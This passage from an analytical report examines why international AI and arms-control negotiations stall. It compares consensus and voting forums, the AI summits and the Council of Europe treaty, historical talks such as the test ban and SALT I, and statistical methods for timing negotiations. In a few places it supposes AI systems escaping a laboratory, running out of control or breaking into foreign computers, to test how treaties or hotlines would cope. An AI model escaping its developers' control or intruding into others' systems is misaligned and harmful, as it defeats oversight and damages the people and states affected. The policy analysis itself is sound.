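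Russia did the most to slow the conference down. Its objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, according to *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Cyprus Mail. The United States and Israel also opposed binding rules. Antena 3 reports that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement too, and that diplomats saw the Americans, unlike the Russians, as working in good faith towards a text. Even if Russia had dropped its objections, the conference would probably not have agreed to negotiate a treaty.

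China and Iran were reportedly open to a new protocol. They may have been sincere, but their position carried little risk while other governments were certain to block one. Under consensus rules, a state that privately objects has a reason to stay quiet and let another state take the blame. Researchers therefore can't tell how many states oppose a treaty by counting those that speak against it.

Judged by what governments had promised, the weapons talks didn't stall, because the expert group reported on time and the conference gave it a new mandate. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026, however, and campaigners described the outcome as another failure. Procedural disputes also kept the conference from its more routine work of reviewing how states were carrying out the existing convention, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, complained.

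A forum can meet on schedule and still do little. The CCW parties' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. The parties skipped the general debate and set the dates for 2026.

### The same subject without a veto

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, and no state can block a decision alone. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. The resolution led to two days of talks in New York the following May, attended by officials from 96 countries. In October 2026, 163 states supported a call from one of the Assembly's committees for negotiations on an instrument, according to a Red Cross statement quoted by Anews.

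Most of the same governments thus dealt with the same weapons in both forums within a few weeks. They called for negotiations in the forum where they could vote, but could not agree to use the word "negotiations" in the one that required consensus. This is better evidence that the decision rule matters than any comparison between forums on different subjects.

An Assembly resolution is also easier for governments to support because it doesn't oblige anyone to give up a weapon. Support shrank as the commitment became more specific. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules at the Review Conference, and 76 had said by September that they were ready to move to negotiations.

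Seventy of those 76 states were parties to the CCW, or 55 percent of its members. They would have won a simple majority vote but fallen short of the 86 needed for two-thirds. In September 2025 only 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft (Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*). According to WILPF, a women's peace organization, the count passed 70 in March 2026, after a group of African states joined. This growth could have changed the result in a body that votes, but because the CCW works by consensus, it put more pressure on the opponents without removing their power to block.

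That helps explain why opponents of a treaty favor the Geneva forum. Russia told the preparatory meeting that taking the issue anywhere else would be counterproductive. But South Africa, which wanted a treaty, also warned against leaving, because the CCW includes the countries with advanced weapons. A treaty negotiated elsewhere might not include them. The United States, Russia and China, for example, have never joined the ban on cluster munitions, which its supporters negotiated outside the CCW and adopted in 2008.

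### REAIM: governments can stay out

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023 to discuss military AI broadly. Each summit produces a non-binding text. No state can veto it, and each government decides whether to endorse it.

In The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a general call to action. The hosts had not invited Russia. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 governments, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed Blueprint for Action. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the final text, and neither the United States nor China did.

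Endorsements fell by more than 40 percent while the rule and the subject stayed the same, so neither can explain the fall. More specific texts may have discouraged some governments from endorsing. For the United States, the change of president is the more obvious reason, because the Biden administration had promoted similar principles in its own declaration.

China's refusal in Seoul is harder to explain. According to press reports at the time, the blueprint stressed human control over the use of nuclear weapons. If so, China declined to endorse a text containing that idea two months before Xi and Biden agreed on it in Lima. China may have objected to another part of the blueprint. It may also have preferred to make the promise directly to the United States, in return for the same promise and some credit.

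### From Bletchley to New Delhi

At the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm.

The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop proposals before the next summit for severe-risk thresholds, the points at which a model would be too dangerous to release without further protection. China took part in Seoul but didn't sign the ministers' statement.

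Paris hosted that summit in February 2025 as the AI Action Summit. Its declaration covered jobs, energy use and access to AI but set no thresholds. Judged by the steps that had been announced, this is the clearest stall in the series. It is easy to miss because the summit took place on time and ended with a signed declaration.

About 60 countries signed the declaration in Paris, including China and India, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned there that too much regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government complained that the declaration lacked practical detail on global governance and did too little on national security. A vaguer text would have eased the American objection but strengthened the British one. The chair in Geneva faced the same difficulty with "shall" and "should" and had to delete the paragraph, whereas the French hosts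 could publish their declaration without the two signatures.

Eighty-eight countries and international organizations initially endorsed the declaration from India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026. They included China, as well as the United States and Britain, which had declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration a year earlier. The commitments were voluntary and mostly concerned spreading the benefits of AI. The American delegation said at the summit that it rejected global governance of AI, which suggests that its endorsement committed it to little.

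### The UN Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts in August 2025. Both deal only with non-military AI. The dialogue is open to every UN member, which matters to the countries that other forums leave out. In 2024 a UN advisory body reviewed seven international AI initiatives and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them.

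The Assembly set up both bodies without a vote, but in February 2026 it appointed the panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Under a consensus rule, the two votes against would have blocked the panel. However, many of the leading AI companies are based in the United States, and without its support the panel may have trouble getting information about their newest models.

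The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva in July 2026, and the second is due to take place in New York in 2027. The co-chairs write a summary of each session, which governments don't have to sign. A summary achieves less than a joint statement, but the dialogue can't stall over a disputed text unless it tries to negotiate one. It would stall if a session didn't take place or the co-chairs published nothing. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is supposed to assess evidence without recommending policies, which should spare it some arguments but also limits what it can change.

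### A treaty and what it left out

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, is the only one of the six forums to have produced a treaty. Its 46 member states began negotiating it in 2022 with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan. The organization adopted the text in May 2024, and the United States signed when the treaty opened for signature that September. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three from member states, to take effect.

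The treaty requires governments to make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The negotiators reached agreement partly by leaving things out:

- The treaty doesn't cover national defense.
- Governments don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security.
- It mostly exempts research and development on systems that nobody is using yet.
- It applies fully to public authorities, but each government can choose other measures for private companies.

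These exceptions would exclude most of what the American and Chinese governments discuss. The treaty does not cover an army's targeting software, and it might not cover an unreleased model that escapes from a laboratory. Letting states choose how to treat private companies made it easier for the United States to take part, since it has no general federal law on AI. The treaty may still help someone wrongly denied a benefit by a government algorithm, but it is poor evidence that states could agree on a treaty about frontier models.

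The membership also helped. China took no part, and the Council of Europe had expelled Russia in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine. Most of the participating governments already accepted the European Convention on Human Rights, so they were applying shared rules to a new technology. Negotiators in Geneva also started from shared rules, the laws of war, but disagreed about whether those rules needed adding to.

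### Do more members mean less content?

The AI summits best fit the claim that adding countries to a forum weakens its agreements. Between Bletchley and New Delhi, the number of signatories roughly tripled, and the declarations included less about catastrophic risk. But each host chose its own theme, and the American government changed during that period. India might have written much the same declaration even if only 28 countries had been signing it, as at Bletchley.

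Comparing the forums gives weaker support to the claim that larger forums produce weaker agreements. Nearly 60 governments negotiated the Council of Europe's treaty, while the G7's seven members have a voluntary code. The US–China dialogue has only two members, and it has no published rules for its incident channel. The largest forum does have the weakest output, but its members designed the forum to work that way.

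REAIM suggests that a large membership doesn't have to weaken a text when states can decline to sign, because hosts can keep the strong language and accept fewer signatures. Attendance remained high in A Coruña, but fewer governments endorsed the text. Under consensus, new members weaken a text only if they would accept less than the most reluctant existing member. Adding 20 countries without autonomous weapons would hardly have changed the result in Geneva.

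### Do smaller groups move faster?

The G7 agreed on its code of conduct in October 2023, about five months after starting the Hiroshima process. It moved much faster than the CCW, but it was asking companies, not governments, to change their behavior, and its members are close allies. In contrast, the United States and China let more than two years pass between their first two official rounds of talks.

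The Council of Europe's negotiators finished a treaty in about two years. The CCW's group spent longer than that on its non-binding elements under its last mandate alone. The speed of negotiations seems to depend more on whether the governments hold similar views than on how many take part. Small groups may be faster simply because governments form them with others they already agree with.

A group of like-minded states can also reach agreement quickly because it excludes the governments whose behavior worries its members. The G7 could probably write rules on autonomous weapons without Russian procedural objections, but Russia would have no obligation to follow the rules. The value of such an agreement depends on its subject. A shared test for dangerous models is useful even if only seven countries run it, but a promise not to deploy a weapon is much less attractive when a rival has made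 no such promise.

### Why six forums can't settle it

The Council of Europe's forum lets unwilling states stay out, does not cover national defense, and excludes China and Russia. Any of these features could explain why it is the only forum to have produced a treaty, but there are too few forums to tell which, if any, does. Someone who compared enough features would find one that fit by chance.

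States also choose the rules and can use them to get the outcome they want. They tend to insist on consensus where they have most to lose, as with weapons. A consensus forum may therefore produce little partly because of the subject that led governments to demand a veto. UN General Assembly records show that when the Assembly discussed autonomous weapons in 2023, one delegation called the draft resolution one-sided and wanted the work to continue in Geneva under consensus.

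Comparing outcomes within one forum is more informative than comparing different forums. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned blinding lasers by consensus but has not banned autonomous weapons, so the consensus rule alone can't explain the lack of a ban. The United States endorsed the text of the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summit in 2024 but refused to in 2026, although the forum's decision rule had not changed, so either US preferences or the text must have changed.

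If the CCW's new mandate fails in 2028, supporters of a treaty may take the issue to the General Assembly or start separate negotiations, where they wouldn't need consensus. If the consensus rule weakened the text, they should be able to restore the deleted paragraph on making and transferring weapons fairly quickly. If they still can't agree on it when they don't need consent from Russia and the United States, those two countries' objections had been hiding disagreement among the other states.

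## Historical cases: test-ban, SALT and US–China cyber talks

The files on the current AI talks may stay closed for decades, so the best evidence of what negotiators privately wanted comes from older talks. The nuclear test-ban talks of 1958–1963 stalled over inspections. In SALT I, the US–Soviet talks of 1969–1972 on limiting long-range nuclear weapons, a secret channel bypassed the official delegation. The US–China talks on hacking broke off over a criminal case in 2014 but led to an accord in 2015. Each case shows one cause of delay more clearly than the AI talks do, although other causes also contributed in each. The first two have large declassified records. Most files on the cyber talks are still closed, so that case relies on public documents and security companies' reports.

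### The test ban: twenty inspections or three

In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva and designed a network of 170 monitoring posts. They expected it to detect 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). But a small underground test can look like an earthquake on a seismograph, and the scientists didn't settle who would decide when inspectors could visit the site of a suspicious tremor. That autumn the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing and began negotiating a permanent ban.

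By the spring of 1960 the test-ban negotiators had two main questions left for their leaders: how many inspections to allow, and how long to suspend small underground tests. The leaders were due to meet in Paris that May, but on 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and the summit collapsed. In August the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, while the American figure was 20, according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, after it had resumed testing, and the three-power talks ended two months later after 353 meetings.

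The American figure came from a rule of thumb used by Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, who wanted one inspection for every five unidentified tremors. Soviet scientists estimated no more than 60 such tremors a year, which meant 12 inspections, while the Americans thought there might be 100, which meant 20 (Dean, 1963, *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*).

Better seismology then reduced the number of unidentified tremors. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the File* (1963), a note by CIA director John McCone, records that in February 1963 William Foster, the head of the US arms control agency, expected only 40 or 50 a year. Dean's rule would then give eight to ten inspections, close to the official American position of ten. But Foster also thought American intelligence could explain perhaps half of these tremors, which would reduce the inspections to four or five.

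A simplified calculation shows how much this mattered. Suppose a country secretly carries out six tests in a year, about the minimum McCone's note gives for turning one experimental device into a weapon of limited use. Inspectors choose sites at random and always recognize a test site. Their chance of catching at least one test would be:

| Unexplained tremors, including the six tests | Three inspections | Seven inspections |
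|---|---|---|
| 45 | 36% | 66% |
| 25 | 58% | 90% |

With good intelligence, three inspections would catch a violation almost as often as seven would without it, but American officials could not easily make this argument in public because some of their monitoring stations were secret. McCone also doubted that the system would work, because he thought the Soviet Union could spread a useful series of tests over several sites without anyone detecting it.

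### What Dean told Kuznetsov

In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy accepting what he took to be an American offer of two to four inspections. He thought Dean had made the offer that autumn to Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister. Kennedy replied in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten.

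Foster gave the American version in Geneva the following March. He said Dean had spoken of "a small number" on 30 October and of eight to ten on 7 November, and that after the second meeting a Soviet aide had checked the figure with Dean's aide and repeated it correctly (Office of the Historian, *Disto 1129 from Geneva, March 1*). No interpreter had attended, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

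The Soviet side may still have believed its own version. A Soviet official told the American editor Norman Cousins that Kennedy's science adviser had also said two or three inspections would be enough, and that Soviet leaders felt "hoodwinked" when Kennedy refused (Rusk, in *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*). The complaint could have been sincere or a way to press for the lower number, and we can't tell which from the American records cited here. Even allies disagreed about what they had heard. The American ambassador and his British colleague met Khrushchev together in April 1963. The ambassador recorded Khrushchev as saying that he could agree only on the basis of no inspections, but his British colleague deleted the sentence from his own version (Kohler, *Telegram 2727 from Moscow, April 25*).

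By then the West was asking for seven inspections and the Soviet Union was offering three. In a joint letter, printed in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told Khrushchev that this difference "should not be impossible to resolve". They were more worried that Khrushchev wanted to agree on the number before discussing procedures. The West wanted to settle most of the procedures first, since a quota of seven would achieve little if the host could obstruct every visit.

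In private, the gap was even smaller. Foster thought six inspections would be enough, and Burr and Montford write that Kennedy was willing to consider five if he was satisfied with how the inspections would work. That left the two governments only two inspections a year apart, so they presumably had some other disagreement.

Khrushchev worried about what inspectors might see, writing in his memoirs that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Coe and Vaynman describe this problem, in which inspection reveals more than whether a state is complying. American officials had a similar worry about Plowshare, their program for using nuclear explosions in engineering. Glenn Seaborg, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, objected to a treaty clause that would have made the United States show its devices to other countries, according to the Office of the Historian's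 *Memorandum for the Record* (1963).

Kennedy also faced opposition at home. At the same meeting, in April 1963, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the heads of the armed forces opposed a test ban. If they had testified against a treaty in the Senate, it would probably have failed. So even if Khrushchev had accepted five inspections, Kennedy might not have been able to get a treaty ratified.

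### Leaving out the underground tests

On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev told the British and American envoys in Moscow that he would no longer accept even one inspection. When the American envoy, Averell Harriman, assured him that inspectors wouldn't spy, Khrushchev compared the West to a cat that promises to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. But he was ready to ban tests in the atmosphere, outer space and under water, because that ban required no inspectors (Harriman, in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*). The negotiators initialed a treaty ten days later. The Soviet side stopped insisting on a non-aggression pact, and the Americans gave up a clause on peaceful explosions in return for one that let countries withdraw.

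The speed suggests that inspection had been the main obstacle, but removing the need for inspectors was not enough by itself. The West had proposed almost the same partial ban in August 1962, and Khrushchev rejected the idea until late spring 1963. Burr and Montford give much of the credit to secret letters between the leaders and to a conciliatory speech by Kennedy that June. Khrushchev had also fallen out with China, which was developing its own bomb, and Harriman thought he wanted the treaty partly to isolate Beijing.

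The partial ban also solved Kennedy's problem with the Joint Chiefs, who accepted it on condition that underground testing continued and monitoring improved. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19. Dropping the underground ban removed both the need for inspectors and the Chiefs' main objection, so we can't tell from this case which obstacle mattered more.

The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty ended atmospheric tests by the countries that signed it, which eliminated most of the fallout. It did little to slow the arms race, because underground tests became routine. Governments did not adopt a comprehensive ban until 1996, and the United States has never ratified it.

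AI negotiators could copy the method by leaving out whatever needs intrusive inspection, but it would be harder to find something as useful as the atmospheric ban to keep. Other countries could detect an atmospheric explosion by sampling the air, while a training run leaves no such trace abroad. Governments also owned the bombs and decided when to test them, whereas private companies train most frontier models. The test-ban talks took nearly five years, and AI companies would replace their models several times in that period. A rule against letting AI agents break into foreign computers comes closest to the atmospheric ban, because the victims could sometimes detect a violation, but like the 1963 treaty, it would leave the underlying competition largely untouched.

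### The hotline and the Cuban missile crisis

A hotline was easier to negotiate than a test ban. In 1958, the economist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin suggested a direct link between the American and Soviet leaders. The United States formally proposed one in April 1962 and the Soviet Union submitted a draft in June, but the talks then stalled, according to Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*.

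In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over the Soviet deployment of nuclear missiles in Cuba. Some of the leaders' messages took many hours to arrive. The United States again proposed a hotline that December, the Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, and the two signed an agreement on 20 June. The line, a pair of teletype links, opened on 30 August (Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*).

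The crisis also made both leaders more interested in a test ban, but they still did not agree on inspections. Their representatives met ten times in January 1963 before the Soviet side ended the private talks. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the meetings quotes an American assessment that Moscow still wanted a treaty but was trying to get better terms. Within nine months of the crisis, the two governments had agreed on a telegraph line and given up on a comprehensive ban. A shock seems to help most when a proposal is already on the table and is easy to accept.

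US and Soviet leaders didn't use the hotline in the weeks before the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, although tension was rising. Once the war began, they exchanged 20 messages in six days. Some were reassuring, but on 10 June the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, warned of a clash that would lead to "a grave catastrophe", and President Lyndon Johnson moved a fleet closer to Syria. Miller concludes that a hotline can make a crisis worse as well as better. Simon and Simon add that hotlines are a poor way to negotiate, partly because they can move faster than the diplomatic channels that give leaders information.

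AI makes that problem worse. In 1967 each leader could ask his own armed forces where their ships were. A government that receives a warning about a runaway AI agent may have to ask a company, whose engineers may not yet know what happened. A hotline for AI incidents could still be worth having, but the first message sent on it would often be a guess.

### SALT I: two channels

SALT I opened in Helsinki in November 1969. Gerard Smith, the director of the US arms control agency, led the American delegation, which included senior military and technical experts. The two governments soon disagreed about what to limit. The Soviet Union wanted a treaty on missile defenses first, while the United States insisted on limiting offensive missiles at the same time because the Soviet Union was building them quickly.

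In January 1971 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, began discussing the question privately with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. After four months they reached a compromise under which the governments would concentrate on a treaty on missile defenses and agree on "certain measures" to limit offensive weapons along with it. Nixon announced it on 20 May 1971. The State Department and the Russian foreign ministry later published both men's records of the talks in *Soviet-American Relations: The Détente Years, 1969–1972* (2007).

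Smith had kept negotiating in Vienna without knowing about these talks. In early May his Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, sounded him out on ideas that Kissinger was discussing with Dobrynin, and Smith couldn't tell what lay behind them. He learned of the deal just before the announcement. In his memoir *Doubletalk* (1980), he complained that the secret talks had wasted the delegation's expertise and let the Soviet side compare two American positions.

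The back channel broke a deadlock that had lasted about a year. Dobrynin could speak for the Soviet leadership, and Kissinger could make an offer without first clearing it with every department. The delegation might also have succeeded. Smith thought it could have reached much the same compromise if Nixon had given it the authority.

Kissinger's most serious error was telling Dobrynin that the United States could accept a freeze on offensive weapons with or without submarine-launched missiles. The Joint Chiefs wanted those missiles included, and the American delegation spent much of the next year arguing for this with Soviet negotiators who had reason to think the White House didn't care.

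In April 1972 Kissinger flew secretly to Moscow without anyone from the delegation and relied on a Soviet interpreter. He came back with a Soviet offer to include submarines in the agreement, with a limit of 950 missiles on 62 boats. The American limit in the final agreement was 710 missiles on 44 boats. Raymond Garthoff, who served on the delegation and later wrote a history of the period, thought the Soviet ceiling was so high that it barely restricted the Soviet navy. Kissinger argued in defense that the Soviet Union could go above 740 only by scrapping older missiles, so reaching 950 meant giving up 210 of them.

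The unequal numbers drew opposition in the United States. Congress approved the agreement but also passed an amendment by Senator Henry Jackson asking that any future treaty not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. The amendment narrowed the terms that later American negotiators could accept.

### How Washington settled its disputes

Nixon's government was secretive, but it had a reasonably good system for resolving disputes between departments. A committee called the Verification Panel brought together State, Defense, the Joint Chiefs, the CIA and Smith's agency. For each weapon, its staff studied how the Soviet Union might cheat, how soon the United States would notice and how it could respond. They then combined possible limits into packages. Nixon chose among these and sent the delegation written instructions.

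A department that opposed a limit therefore had to explain what the Soviet Union could gain by breaking it. The system also gave Kissinger great influence, because he chaired the panel and could keep disagreements open until Nixon decided. Experts in the departments supplied him with analysis for talks that most of them didn't know about.

The Joint Chiefs supported the final agreements but wanted assurances that the United States would go ahead with new weapons, including the Trident submarine. They had made similar demands in 1963. In both cases, the Chiefs might have blocked the agreement, and the president won their consent by promising more weapons.

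An AI version of the Verification Panel would need people from the companies, since no department knows as much about an unreleased model as its developer does. It would also have nothing as easy to count as a missile silo. The SALT agreement restricted launchers, but in 1970 the United States began deploying missiles with several warheads each, and both countries' warhead totals rose steeply during the decade. A cap on AI chips could fail in the same way if better training methods let developers build more capable models with the same number of chips.

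The lesson about back channels is quite relevant to AI. Two trusted officials can decide in private whether two subjects belong in one agreement, but a private conversation is a bad way to settle what a technical term means. AI agreements depend on terms, such as "incident", that even specialists use differently. Kissinger could have avoided his mistake about submarines by asking the delegation one question, but an AI negotiator would have to know which company to ask.

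### US–China cyber talks

The United States and China set up a working group on cybersecurity in April 2013, and it first met in July. The Americans mainly wanted China to stop stealing companies' secrets, but they treated spying on governments as normal. China had little reason to accept this distinction, especially after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance that June.

On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department announced charges against five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies and a trade union, the very activity the US–China cyber working group had met to discuss. China denied the charges and suspended the group the same day, so the talks broke down rather than stalled.

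The working group never resumed, but after 16 months the presidents reached an accord. In the summer of 2015 American officials let it be known that they were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that had benefited from hacking. Xi Jinping was due in Washington in September for a state visit, which sanctions would have spoiled. He sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to negotiate beforehand. On 25 September Xi and Barack Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. They also promised a ministerial dialogue twice a year and a hotline for problems that arose in handling each other's requests for help.

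The threat of sanctions and the approaching visit came at the same time, so it is hard to say which persuaded Beijing to agree. Either would have been less effective if Washington had asked for more. The accord did not cover spying on governments, although the United States had just discovered the theft of millions of federal employees' records. As in 1963, the two sides agreed after setting aside the activity that neither was willing to give up.

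### Did China keep the 2015 accord?

The security company CrowdStrike reported in October 2015 that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the accord. CrowdStrike had blocked the attempts, so it couldn't be sure what the hackers wanted. The accord bans theft only for commercial purposes, and a break-in at a drug company looks the same from outside whatever its purpose.

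In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), another security company, FireEye, examined 262 break-ins by 72 groups it suspected of being based in China. Break-ins fell from dozens a month in 2013 to fewer than ten by the spring of 2016, but the decline began in mid-2014, over a year before the accord. FireEye pointed to Xi's reorganization of the armed forces, public exposure of the hackers and American pressure as other possible causes. The charges that ended the working group may thus have reduced hacking more than the working group did.

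Companies can count only the break-ins they find, so better concealment may explain some of the decline. American officials initially said that commercial theft had fallen. By late 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior National Security Agency official, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the accord, and the Justice Department had charged hackers it tied to China's civilian intelligence service. Most likely, the military's easily detected commercial hacking declined for a few years and more careful hackers later took over part of the work. China has always denied breaking its promise.

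Private companies at least provided some independent evidence of cyberattacks, because they ran the targeted networks. They would be less help with an AI accident inside a laboratory, where the only witnesses may work for the company responsible. AI agents can also attack many targets before a dialogue that meets twice a year has time to discuss them.

The danger of prosecution also applies to AI. If Washington warned Beijing that an American company's agent had broken into Chinese computers, Chinese prosecutors could use the warning to charge the company's engineers. Washington would then be reluctant to send another. Governments could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on whether warnings can be used as evidence in court.

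### Calls that nobody answered

The United States and China have had a hotline between their presidents since 1998 and one between their defense ministries since 2008. In April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan, American officials tried for roughly half a day to reach anyone in Beijing who would talk to them. Kurt Campbell, then the White House's top official for Asia, said in 2021 that the few times Washington had used the hotline, it had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, and the defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused, and its defense ministry later said Washington had not created the right atmosphere.

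The defense line works by appointment, so even with working equipment, China can decline a call by not agreeing to a time. Chinese officers may also lack the authority to speak until their leaders have settled on a position. Some Chinese officials also argue that a reliable hotline would encourage American patrols near China, much as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed.

The record is mixed. The top American general, Mark Milley, spoke to his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and January 2021 to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. The generals arranged those calls, and neither government had just been embarrassed in public. A sudden AI accident would be more like the collision or the balloon.

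The argument about patrols is weaker for AI, because a warning about an escaped agent doesn't make it safer for the sender to approach the other country's coast. But officials answering an AI hotline would still need the authority to acknowledge a message and ask a technical question before their leaders decide whom to blame.

### Talks that ended in agreement

All three cases ended in agreement, which makes the remedies look more reliable than they are. NATO and the Warsaw Pact negotiated in Vienna from 1973 to 1989 over reducing conventional forces in central Europe, but never agreed on a treaty. For much of that time they argued about how many soldiers the Pact already had. NATO's estimate was over 150,000 higher than the Pact's own figure. The dispute was about numbers and inspection, much like the test ban, but nobody found a partial agreement that both sides would accept. They agreed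 on a treaty in a new forum in 1990, after Mikhail Gorbachev had changed Soviet policy and accepted intrusive inspection.

Comparing the parts of a negotiation that succeeded with those that failed reduces the bias, because the governments and the period stay the same. The test-ban talks produced a ban on atmospheric tests but not on underground ones. SALT I limited launchers but not multiple warheads. The United States had proposed a ban on multiple warheads with inspections on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union had proposed one that would have let it keep testing and catch up. Neither proposal had much chance of acceptance. Both comparisons support the view that limits are easier to agree on when neither side has to let inspectors in. But the multiple-warhead case also fits the theory of shifting power, since the United States was ahead and the Soviet Union didn't want to freeze its disadvantage.

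## Statistical and experimental studies

Researchers must compare many negotiations to say how long talks usually take or how often a hostile legislature delays them. Most who do this study trade, because governments have signed hundreds of trade agreements and usually announce when talks begin and when they succeed.

### How long trade talks take

Moser and Rose (2012), in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, timed the talks behind 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. They searched news reports for the day governments announced that talks would begin and the day they announced a deal. The talks took 28 months on average.

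To explain the differences, they used a Cox model, which estimates the hazard of a negotiation. This is the rate at which talks that are still going reach a deal:

h(t) = h₀(t) exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is a baseline that can rise or fall as talks continue, each x is a feature of the talks, and each β measures how much that feature raises or lowers the hazard. A lower hazard means slower talks.

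| Feature of the talks | Coefficient | Change in the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many countries | −0.642 (per log unit) | Falls by 36% |
| Countries from more than one region | −0.687 | Falls by 50% |
| Twice the ratio of trade to GDP | 0.585 (per log unit) | Rises by 50% |
| Twice the income per person | 0.245 (per log unit) | Rises by 19% |

American participation made no clear difference, and neither did the amount the countries already exported to each other.

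Moser and Rose chose their 88 negotiations from signed agreements, so all of them had succeeded. Their results describe how long successful talks take but don't measure how likely talks are to succeed. If large groups also fail more often, the study understates how much harder it is to negotiate in them.

Moser and Rose also argue that global trade rounds grew longer as more countries joined. The first round, in 1947, had 23 participants and took six months, while the Uruguay Round had 123 and took 91. But the Dillon Round of 1960–1962, with 26 participants, took 22 months, three times as long as the earlier Torquay Round, which had 38. Later rounds also took on harder subjects than tariffs, so the number of countries is only part of the explanation.

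*Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (Simonelli, 2011) looked beyond trade at 168 multilateral agreements. When an intergovernmental organization made the first proposal, security talks took longer and other talks were shorter. Governments may turn to such an organization when a security problem is already hard to solve, so the organization may not have caused the delay. *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* (Gilligan and Simonelli) describes a database of 170 negotiations that records who made the first proposal, how many states took part and how long the talks lasted.

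Temporary agreements seem to be quicker to negotiate. In *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015) drew a random sample of agreements on different subjects and found that bargaining lasted twice as long when the agreement was not temporary. This supports Fearon's prediction that governments bargain hardest over terms they expect to last. However, governments may choose temporary agreements mainly for easy subjects, in which case adding an end date to an agreement on a difficult subject would save less time.

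Newer datasets include trade negotiations that broke down and failed attempts to form military alliances between 1860 and 1945. In the alliance talks, an offer of trade cooperation made agreement more likely, so issue linkage can help in security negotiations too. *Multilateral Trade Bargaining* uses declassified tariff offers and counter-offers for individual products, which let researchers see which countries changed their offers and when. The United States and China have published no comparable record of their AI talks.

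### Counting talks that have not ended

Leaving out unfinished talks makes negotiations look shorter than they are. Survival analysis, the family of methods that includes the Cox model, can use unfinished talks because any agreement will take longer than the time already spent. Statisticians call such cases censored.

Suppose a researcher follows six dialogues. Three reach agreement, after 6, 12 and 24 months. The other three are still open when the researcher stops following them, after 9, 18 and 30 months.

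| Month | Dialogues still under observation | Agreements that month | Estimated share without an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 12 | 4 | 1 | 83% × 3/4 = 63% |
| 24 | 2 | 1 | 63% × 1/2 = 31% |

The dialogue last observed at 9 months counts in the first row and then drops out, since nobody knows whether it was still open at 12 months. Including the open dialogues, the median time to agreement is 24 months, and 31 percent of dialogues would still have no agreement after 24 months. The three finished dialogues alone took 14 months on average, which makes two years look slow.

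The Kaplan–Meier estimate assumes that dialogues that drop out of the data have the same prospects as those that remain. A dialogue that has quietly ended breaks this assumption, because the researcher counts it as open and likely to succeed eventually. Treating collapse as a separate outcome would solve the problem if governments announced collapses, but they rarely do.

The US–China AI talks would be hard to enter in such a dataset. As of 4 December 2026, they had lasted anywhere from under three months to about 37 months, depending on which meeting counts as the start. The researcher would also have to decide whether the September agreement on an incident channel ended the negotiation or was a step in it.

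### Do domestic hurdles delay agreements?

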